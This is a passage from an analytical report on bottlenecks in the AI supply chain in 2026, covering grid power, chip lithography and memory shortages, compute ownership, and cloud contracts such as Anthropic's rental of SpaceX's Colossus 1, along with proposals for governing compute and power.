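China, by contrast, can add power quickly but cannot freely buy the best chips, so its lead in generation gives it less AI computing than the comparison with the United States suggests. That comparison is also based on capacity, which overstates the output of wind and solar plants because they run only part of the time. China's electricity would matter much more if its chipmakers caught up.

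Electricity may become a greater constraint on AI in the United States, relative to chips, later in the decade. The shortage of memory chips could ease after 2027, but a transmission line that a utility starts planning now may not carry power until the early 2030s. On current trends, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025. On-site gas generation and flexible demand would then have to cover much of the gap between demand and grid supply.

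### Who can charge for power and who can refuse it

A scarce grid connection is worth a great deal to an AI company, but the grid operator collects little of that value. American regulators require operators to run their queues first come, first served and to charge almost nothing for a place. Works in Progress proposes auctioning the fastest places, which would let operators charge closer to what developers would pay. Power plants that are already connected can collect more of the value, as PJM's auction showed. But an IEA study of share prices since the launch of ChatGPT found no general benefit for the energy sector. Makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, along with some nuclear companies and start-ups, had become more closely tied to AI. Investors seem to expect suppliers of scarce equipment to profit more than sellers of electricity.

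Several parties can refuse power to a data centre:

- **Utilities and grid operators** can turn down new connections. Ireland's grid operator froze new data centre projects in 2022, except for those that could generate their own power, as Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, recounts. An operator can also cut the supply of customers who have accepted interruptible service, but this normally happens for short periods when the grid is under strain.
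- **Governments and regulators** can stop construction across a whole territory. Singapore halted approvals in 2019 and now allows new data centres only under strict efficiency rules.
- **Local opponents** can block individual sites. Three-quarters of Americans oppose new data centres in their communities, according to a survey by the news site Heatmap that Gillin (2026), in *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power*, cites. In November 2026, DCD reported that localities across the country had voted in moratoria and other restrictions.
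- **Fuel suppliers** matter most to sites that leave the grid. EQT, the largest American gas producer, has agreed to supply a planned off-grid site in Pennsylvania that could run 4.4 gigawatts of AI computing. The Information also reports that EQT has quickly filled the available space on its Appalachian pipeline, which took a decade to build. Developers who avoid the queue for a grid connection may find another for gas.

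Local opposition to data centres draws partly on fears about household bills, and opponents can win a local vote even while analysts disagree about why prices have risen. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. However, Ostrovsky notes that states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

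Each of these parties can stop a project at one site, but a developer can usually try another. A national government can set conditions for every site in the country, though the developer may go abroad. Most of these refusals affect only new data centres. In late 2026, withholding electricity mainly slows or moves AI expansion, and it gives no utility or town control over the industry.

### Using the grid to oversee AI

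One proposal from the AI safety field would use large grid connections to oversee AI. The operator of a very large data centre would have to disclose who owns the site, who rents its computers, and whether the site will be used to train or run leading models. Independent auditors would check the answers. Operators that complied could get faster connections or more reliable service. Regulators could also require a tested procedure for shutting the site down in an emergency.

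One partial precedent comes from Hydro-Québec, the power company of the Canadian province of Quebec, which has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining. If a customer requests a connection for another purpose and then uses it for mining, different connection charges can apply. The company can therefore charge two computing businesses differently. A similar rule for AI would depend on the audits, because nobody can tell from a site's power connection which models it runs.

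The proposal acknowledges that energy is less concentrated than chips. Developers could also avoid the rules by building private power plants, dividing the work among smaller sites, or moving to another country. The proposal therefore recommends using the grid as an additional safeguard alongside controls on chips, cloud services and AI developers. Private generation would weaken this safeguard most, and developers already intend to use some at a third of planned American data centres.

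## Accelerator chips: from lithography to finished hardware

Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators but owns no chip factory. It designs the processors and pays other companies, mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, to make them, make the memory, and join the two together. Google and Amazon do the same for the accelerators they design. Each finished chip therefore depends on half a dozen industries, and suppliers are much easier to replace in some of these industries than in others.

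### Design

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialised software, which also checks that the factory can make the result. Akimitsu lists design software, like lithography, as a step with a single supplier, but Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all sell design software. A new supplier would need TSMC's help, because the checks rely on confidential details of how TSMC makes chips.

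Buyers have more alternatives in accelerator design than in most later steps. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, began shipping in 2026. AMD sells competing GPUs, Google has its TPU, Amazon has Trainium and Meta has MTIA. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line. Only very large buyers can justify the expense of developing their own chip, because a first design takes several years and they must then adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

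### Lithography

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many chips. A factory builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light through a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines then add or remove material to form the pattern.

A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3) goes through about 70 of these exposures. Around 20 of them need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. ASML's machines produce this light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser three times in quick succession. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

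Patel expected ASML to build about 70 of them in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. ASML cannot easily go faster because its specialised suppliers, such as the German optics company Zeiss, have not tried to expand much.

A second supplier of EUV machines would probably take longer to emerge than one for any other step. ASML has shipped these machines for about a decade, but chipmakers only began using them in high volume around 2020. Patel thinks that China may have some EUV machines by the end of the decade and that no other competitor is close.

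### Fabrication

TSMC runs the wafers through thousands of steps, including lithography. Its only competitors at the leading edge are Samsung and Intel. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) judge that TSMC has a clear technical lead over both.

Patel estimates that a new factory takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre. Moving a chip to Samsung or Intel also means redesigning it for a different process. Some customers are doing this anyway, including Tesla, which has given Samsung part of the work on its AI5 and AI6 chips while keeping TSMC as a second manufacturer.

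### Memory and packaging

Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) in the same package as the processor. Thousands of short wires connect the stack to the processor. *Total Recall*, a report by the investment bank William Blair, puts the width of this connection at 16 times that of conventional memory. A wider connection moves more data at once, which matters because AI chips spend much of their time fetching model weights.

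SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Micron was behind on HBM4, the version Rubin uses, because customers were asking for speeds that are hard to reach reliably. A new memory plant takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. The Information reported in November that TSMC had begun planning to make 3D DRAM, an advanced type of memory, at Nvidia's request. If TSMC goes ahead, Nvidia will gain a memory supplier but become more dependent on TSMC.

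Advanced packaging usually mounts the processor and the HBM stacks on a slice of silicon that carries the wires between them. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Other companies can already do this work, so TSMC's packaging is easier to replace than lithography, even though its share is about 90%. TSMC has passed some of the work to ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor for chips it planned to sell in China. Google and Amazon use a rival method from Intel for some of their accelerators. These suppliers mainly need to add capacity, which is much easier than inventing a new process.

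### Minerals

The processor is made mostly of silicon, which smelters produce from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. Gallium goes into other parts of a data centre, such as power converters and the lasers in optical links. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, the deposits are spread more widely among countries than the refining is. A country that wants a second source can therefore often build a refinery without finding a new deposit, but cheap Chinese material may drive the refinery out of business, as happened with gallium.

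### How many wafers a gigawatt takes

One gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 N3 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, according to an industry estimate that goes back to Patel's interview in March 2026. Patel gave the wafer counts without a derivation, but used them to work out how many EUV machines a gigawatt requires:

1. The N3 wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV exposures.
2. The memory wafers, and about 6,000 wafers from TSMC's older 5-nanometre generation, bring the total to roughly 2 million.
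3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it manages 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines. Patel says three and a half.

Those machines together cost about $1.2 billion and could supply the chips for a new one-gigawatt data centre every year. The data centre costs around $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices and the machines lasted only one year, the data centre would cost 2.4% more. The machines last about ten years, so the increase would be much smaller.

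SemiAnalysis's other figures are consistent with the wafer count. Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 N3 wafers would yield 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would yield about 350,000, leaving 2.9 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of networking and cooling. That amount of power is plausible, but the wafer count and the GPUs-per-wafer figure both come from SemiAnalysis, so the estimate still lacks independent confirmation.

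Patel expects chipmakers to have about 700 EUV machines by 2030. Those machines could support 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else, but chipmakers will also need them to make chips for phones and other computers. Patel predicts that ASML's output of EUV machines will become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

### What is short in late 2026

Leading-edge wafers and memory are in the shortest supply, and packaging is also short. In March, Chiam and colleagues ranked N3 wafers as the worst shortage. Phones and PCs had used most of TSMC's N3 capacity, but then the main AI chip designers all moved to N3 at about the same time. AI was on course to use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues forecast 86% for 2027. TSMC could not respond quickly because it had no spare cleanroom space (the dust-free factory floor for its machines). Its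 investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

The wafer shortage has lasted through the year. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In December, he joked to an audience of customers and equipment makers that TSMC had no extra wafers and that everyone now knew whose fault it was. *Remember his face* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the joke was aimed at the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials. TSMC has an interest in blaming its suppliers, but the remark fits Patel's prediction that the limit would move from factory space to tools.

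The packaging shortage has eased less than Chiam and colleagues expected. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS capacity was still tight in July and that independent packaging firms were raising their prices. In December, *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) listed packaging, optical parts and circuit boards among the shortages facing Broadcom, which helps Google and others make their own accelerators.

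Memory prices have risen most sharply. DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although they shipped only about 4% more, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

HBM is a large part of the cause. It takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so each wafer moved to HBM removes about three times as much ordinary memory as it adds in HBM. This raised the price of ordinary memory so much that by March it was about as profitable as HBM, or more so. AI companies will probably have to pay more to persuade manufacturers to keep expanding HBM production. The research firm TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce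 Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of memory in a Rubin GPU would cost about $7,000 to $12,700.

DRAM prices are now rising more slowly. Contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, and Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reports an estimate of 20% for the fourth. TrendForce expects quarterly increases in ordinary DRAM prices to shrink to between 0% and 5% by the second half of 2027. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that increases are slowing because long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half the memory sold and makers of phones and PCs cannot absorb much higher prices.

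The memory shortage could continue even as price growth slows. TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, but industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters. Both forecasts could be right if the manufacturers serve customers with long contracts first and cut deliveries to everyone else. SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to help before late 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

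Some forecasts of memory's share of costs look too high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by 50%. That would mean spending on everything else falls by about 9% in 2027, when these companies plan to add many more processors and buildings.

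Prices are also a poor guide to whether wafers or memory is the tighter limit. Patel said in March that memory makers were raising prices steeply and TSMC was not. TSMC instead chooses which customers get its wafers, so the wafer shortage appears as unfilled orders.

### Why compute looks easy to govern

The concentration of this supply chain underlies a well-known argument in AI policy. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can oversee compute more easily than the data and algorithms that also go into AI, for four reasons:

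- **It is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power, which makes them hard to hide.
- **It is excludable.** Suppliers can withhold chips, but not published algorithms.
- **It is quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips, and a chip's rated speed limits how many calculations it can do.
- **A few companies supply it.** A government can track or restrict chips by dealing with a handful of firms.

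Sastry and colleagues suggested that governments could use this to see who is developing advanced AI, steer computing towards useful projects, and enforce rules. They also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and centralise power.

The fourth point has since become stronger in one respect. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all use TSMC's N3 process, so TSMC's production records would cover most of the world's new leading accelerators.

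The third point is now a weaker guide to what AI can do. Patel notes that GPT-5.4 was far better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same H100 could produce more and better output. A regulator who counts chips would have missed that improvement. Detection also becomes harder if developers split training among several sites, which the power shortage encourages.

Custom chips weaken control through Nvidia but not through TSMC. Google has sold about a million of its seventh-generation TPUs to Anthropic, which shows that a frontier developer can get computing on a very large scale without buying it all from Nvidia. But Google could not get enough TPUs for its own data centres and filled some of the space with Nvidia GPUs. When Google asked for more wafers, TSMC reportedly offered only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

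Chinese production is a more serious challenge, because it could bypass both companies. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which costs more and produces fewer working chips. China also has its own memory maker, CXMT. Nvidia's sales forecast for the quarter to January 2027 includes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, so Chinese AI companies have good reason to support domestic suppliers. If these suppliers catch up, the United States and its allies will lose much of their ability to limit China's computing power. The Chinese government could still track and ration it, because China's supply chain also depends on a few companies.

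### Who can set prices and who can refuse to sell

Nvidia has the clearest pricing power. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, meaning that production costs were only about $25 per $100 of sales.

Nvidia can also decide which customers get scarce chips. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products that quarter, and smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year. Patel's interviewer suggested that Nvidia deliberately spreads its chips among small cloud companies to keep any single customer from gaining too much bargaining power. The sales figures are consistent with this, but faster growth in demand from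 smaller companies could also explain them.

Nvidia gained this position partly by ordering early, signing contracts it could not cancel while Google and Amazon were still unsure how much they needed. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. These contracts expose Nvidia to a large risk if demand falls, but until then they leave less supply for its competitors.

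Memory makers have begun to take some of Nvidia's profit. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% next quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion. Its production costs would rise by about 27% and its revenue by 12%. Memory is probably the main reason, although other parts have also become more expensive. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the following financial year, so customers may pay much of the increase.

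TSMC and ASML have charged much less than they could. Patel says ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their performance improved. Both companies sell to customers who will still need them in ten years, and a very high price would encourage those customers to fund a competitor.

Either company could do enormous damage by refusing to sell. TSMC already favours some customers over others, and Chiam and colleagues call it a "kingmaker" for this reason. In 2026 it put AI companies ahead of phone makers. Patel says that among AI companies' orders, TSMC prefers those for general-purpose processors such as Amazon's Graviton, because it expects demand for them to be steadier.

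Cutting off a major customer completely, however, would also hurt the supplier. Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer, and TSMC needs large, reliable orders to pay for its factories. ASML has even fewer buyers for its EUV machines, since only TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron use them in large numbers. ASML would lose a large part of its income if it refused to supply TSMC. So far, the most important refusals, such as the ban on selling EUV machines to China, have come from governments.

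## Data centres and cloud: owning compute and using it

Finished accelerators go to companies that house, power and run them. The models running on them often belong to other companies, so the owner of a machine may not be the one deciding what it does. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, which own data centres and sell time on the machines inside. Some of these cloud companies also develop models that compete with their customers'.

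### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, with about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 at its rated speed. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e.

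Most companies do not publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI works it out indirectly:

1. It estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from reported revenue and typical prices.
2. Nvidia says roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers together, usually around half. Epoch AI divides this among them with the help of analysts' estimates. Microsoft comes out at about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Meta at 13%, and Amazon and Google at 9% each.
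3. It compares the results with the companies' capital spending. Analysts gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's sales in 2024. If that had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a smaller part of Meta's spending than before, which seems unlikely in an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised the figure to 13%.
4. It credits Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group.
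5. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle result.

The combined share is more reliable than the split between companies, because Nvidia's statements limit what the total can be, while most of the estimates for individual companies date from 2024 or January 2025. The method also counts chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before they run, and it omits chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's newsletter put the same rise at about 60% to about two-thirds. The increase is seven or eight percentage points in both versions, so the trend is more reliable than the exact level.

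Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because its figures were not final. Nvidia's accounts suggest the rise may have slowed since then. Its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter ending January 2026, and again over the year to October. But Google and Amazon also install their own chips, which do not appear in Nvidia's accounts.

### Who uses them

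Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
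| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Between 12 and 16 million were running worldwide, so their share was between 38% (6.1 / 16) and 51% (6.1 / 12). The true range is wider because the estimates for each developer are also uncertain. The share would be 27% if all five were at the bottom of their intervals and 16 million H100e were running, and 73% if all five were at the top and only 12 million were running, but both combinations are very unlikely.

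OpenAI's figure is among the firmest, because the company has disclosed its power capacity. Anthropic's figure relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows exactly how those companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many GPUs to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI suggests that the rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics.

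"Using" compute can mean operating the machines or only earning revenue from models that run on them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI gets part of the revenue. Counting those machines would raise OpenAI's compute total by around 25%.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100e, or 18% to 24% of the compute in operation, and owned almost none of it. Their share is probably growing. In one illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and expand 33% a year faster than the world total, which would give them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The owners would still hold the machines, but few other customers would be able to use that much compute.

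### What a cloud contract lets each side do

A cloud contract sets how much compute the customer gets, for how long and at what price. A customer that reserves capacity has to pay for it even if its sales fall. Anthropic disclosed its compute commitments in October 2026, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts them at between $542 billion and $567 billion and reports that some last 20 years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The difference is close to the $246 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend on SpaceX's compute and on leases for its own data centres, so the lower total may leave these out.

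Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand for its models falls, Anthropic must still pay the cloud companies for the compute it has committed to buy.

Some contracts let either side leave after giving notice. The owner can therefore give notice and offer the same machines at a higher rate, and the customer can give notice and ask for a lower one.

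An owner of compute can also learn a good deal about a customer. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, and use this to compete with it. But usage figures alone do not show what the customer's models are doing.

A cloud company can most easily refuse a developer compute before they have signed a contract. The same prospectus warns that the three cloud companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. Amazon's capacity for 2027 is largely sold out, so a developer turned away by one owner may struggle to find another. Anthropic has partly protected itself by spending years on software that assigns its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier cut it off, Anthropic would lose part of its compute but could move its most important work to the remaining chips.

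### Renting from a rival: Colossus 1

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is a good test of whether owning compute gives control over the company that uses it. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It ran short of compute and had to limit customers' use. In May it rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from SpaceX. xAI had built the data centre to train Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude models.

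SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had moved Grok's training to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware explains that many chips must work in close coordination to train a large model, but not to answer users' questions. The mixed chips were therefore much more useful to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

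Within months, the deal had grown to more than twice its original size. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in the two companies' filings:

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | during 2029 |
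| Earliest date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

SpaceX can clearly charge high prices for compute. The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs at $5.27 per GPU per hour, and Epoch AI thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium. Google also rents compute from SpaceX, for $920 million a month (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). At full capacity, the two customers would pay about $48 billion a year. That fits Elon Musk's statement that SpaceX, which he heads, was getting $50 billion a year in revenue from an investment of $35 billion. At that rate, revenue would cover the investment in under nine months, before running costs.

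Its power to deny compute is less certain. In November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could end the agreements and sign new ones at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Doubling the full fee would cost Anthropic another $37 billion a year. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports Musk's reply that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap.

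Musk is right about the contract, but while compute is scarce, Anthropic depends on it more than SpaceX does. Anthropic could not easily replace the machines, while SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June that it could easily find other customers for them. Still, SpaceX would lose a lot of income while it looked. One customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion. That sum would equal about 30% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

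The notice period also gives Anthropic time to prepare. SpaceX cannot end the first agreement before April 2027 or the second before the end of May. According to reports, Anthropic may itself stop renting after the middle of 2027. Musk responded to those reports in November, and 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) quotes him as saying that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back, but that he expected the opposite.

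Musk has also claimed a power to direct Anthropic, writing in May that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." The companies' announcement did not mention this condition, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. SpaceX hardly needs the condition, because it can end the agreement for any reason after the initial period. But that would only remove the compute it supplies. None of the disclosed terms gives SpaceX a say in how Anthropic trains Claude.

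Owning compute did not put SpaceXAI ahead of Anthropic, its tenant. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI owned most of its compute but used about half as much as Anthropic, which rented. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the following quarter. Renting did slow Anthropic down, because it had to turn away some use of its models. But it had several suppliers, including one with a large data centre that the supplier could not use well itself. A developer would be in a weaker position if it had only one supplier, or if it needed compute when every owner was using its own.

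### Companies that own several layers

Google operates in more layers of the AI supply chain than any other AI developer. It designs its own accelerators, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells them through its search engine and cloud business. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion plus debt. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in compute to its TPU chips.

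Owning these layers saves Google the profit margins that other developers pay to Nvidia and cloud companies. It also means no cloud supplier can cut off DeepMind completely. But Google still depends on TSMC and Nvidia. Although it has more compute than any other company in the world, it does not have enough and rents more from SpaceX.

Google also has to choose between its own businesses, because a TPU that it rents to Anthropic earns money for its cloud division but is unavailable to DeepMind. This gives Google a possible motive to shut Anthropic out by withholding TPUs. So far, it has instead expanded its sales to Anthropic, in which it also owns a stake.

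SpaceX became an integrated AI company when it bought xAI. It now runs its own gas turbines and data centres, develops Grok, and has signed a merger agreement with Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. It had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of September 2026, but lacked demand for its own model. In 2025, xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The acquisition gave xAI a much richer parent, and SpaceX has earned a return by renting out computing capacity not needed for Grok.

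Anthropic wants to depend less on the cloud companies that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them. Its rent over five years comes to $125.2 billion. Forlini reports that Broadcom may provide $42 billion of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure, and that two of the competing cloud companies, Google and Amazon, may provide $20 billion and $15 billion.

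### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Claude through its cloud. Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and it has since invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years.

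Critics call such deals circular. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends all of it renting that company's computers. The cloud company gets its $5 billion back as revenue and also owns part of the developer. In effect, it has paid for the shares with computing time. If users later pay enough for the developer's products, the deal is an ordinary way to finance a growing customer. If they don't, the cloud company loses revenue from the developer at the same time as its shares lose value.

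In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about these partnerships. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies gained large equity stakes or rights to a share of revenue. Some also gained rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, or to be the exclusive supplier. The deals required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

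FTC staff saw several risks to competition. Other companies could find it harder to get compute and engineers, developers could find it harder to change suppliers, and cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information that their competitors could not. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The risk the FTC raised, that developers get stuck with one cloud supplier, has since fallen for the two largest customers. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic now rents from at least five companies. The risk may be greater for smaller developers, which have less to offer a second supplier.

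Amazon has less voting power in Anthropic than the size of its investment would suggest. When Fortune reported the stake, $32 billion of it was nonvoting stock and the rest was convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Amazon's influence comes mostly from supplying compute and from its ability to withhold future investment.

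### Is money the real control point?

Companies can buy chips, data centres and power, so some writers argue that control comes from the money to pay for them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that Microsoft, Google and Meta had funded the AI boom on a scale far beyond ordinary venture capital. On this view, a chip shortage mainly determines who must pay the most, and a few companies can outbid everyone else. Spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI estimates that it uses up most of the operating profit of the hyperscalers leading the construction.

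Money could matter even more if the boom ended. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. According to Fortune (2026), American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and accounted for nearly 5% of national output at its peak in the early 1870s.

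This could happen in AI. A developer that has promised to buy compute for many years needs steady revenue or new investors, and a bust could take away both. Anthropic's commitments, for example, total at least $542 billion, or about eight years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Google and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, so they could wait, then buy a struggling developer or hire its staff cheaply.

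Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reaches a similar conclusion, but its argument does not depend on a bust. If AI proves very profitable, infrastructure owners can take much of the profit, and if it does not, they can buy up what is left. Either way, the benefits would spread less widely than after earlier booms.

There are good reasons to doubt that a bust would work out so well for the largest firms. Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, by Mowshowitz's figures, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. Its commitments fall due over many years. A bust would also hurt the companies that own compute by cutting its price. A customer with a 90-day exit clause could demand a lower price or leave, but this would not help with contracts it cannot cancel.

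The largest firms might need rescuing themselves. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges governments to prepare now to refuse them a bailout if the market collapses. A bailout would make Wheeler's outcome more likely, because the largest firms would keep their data centres while smaller competitors failed. Open-weight models would make that outcome less likely. Princeton CITP suggests that these models could survive a bust as assets for others to build on, and cheap compute would make them cheaper to run.

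Wheeler's argument is strongest for developers that have large commitments and little cash. It is weaker for Anthropic, at least judging by its finances in late 2026. Money also doesn't give a developer control quickly, because suppliers need time to build what the developer pays for. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than any other company's ever had at that size, but it still had to limit its customers' use until SpaceX had a data centre available.

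## Models: whether the top layer is scarce

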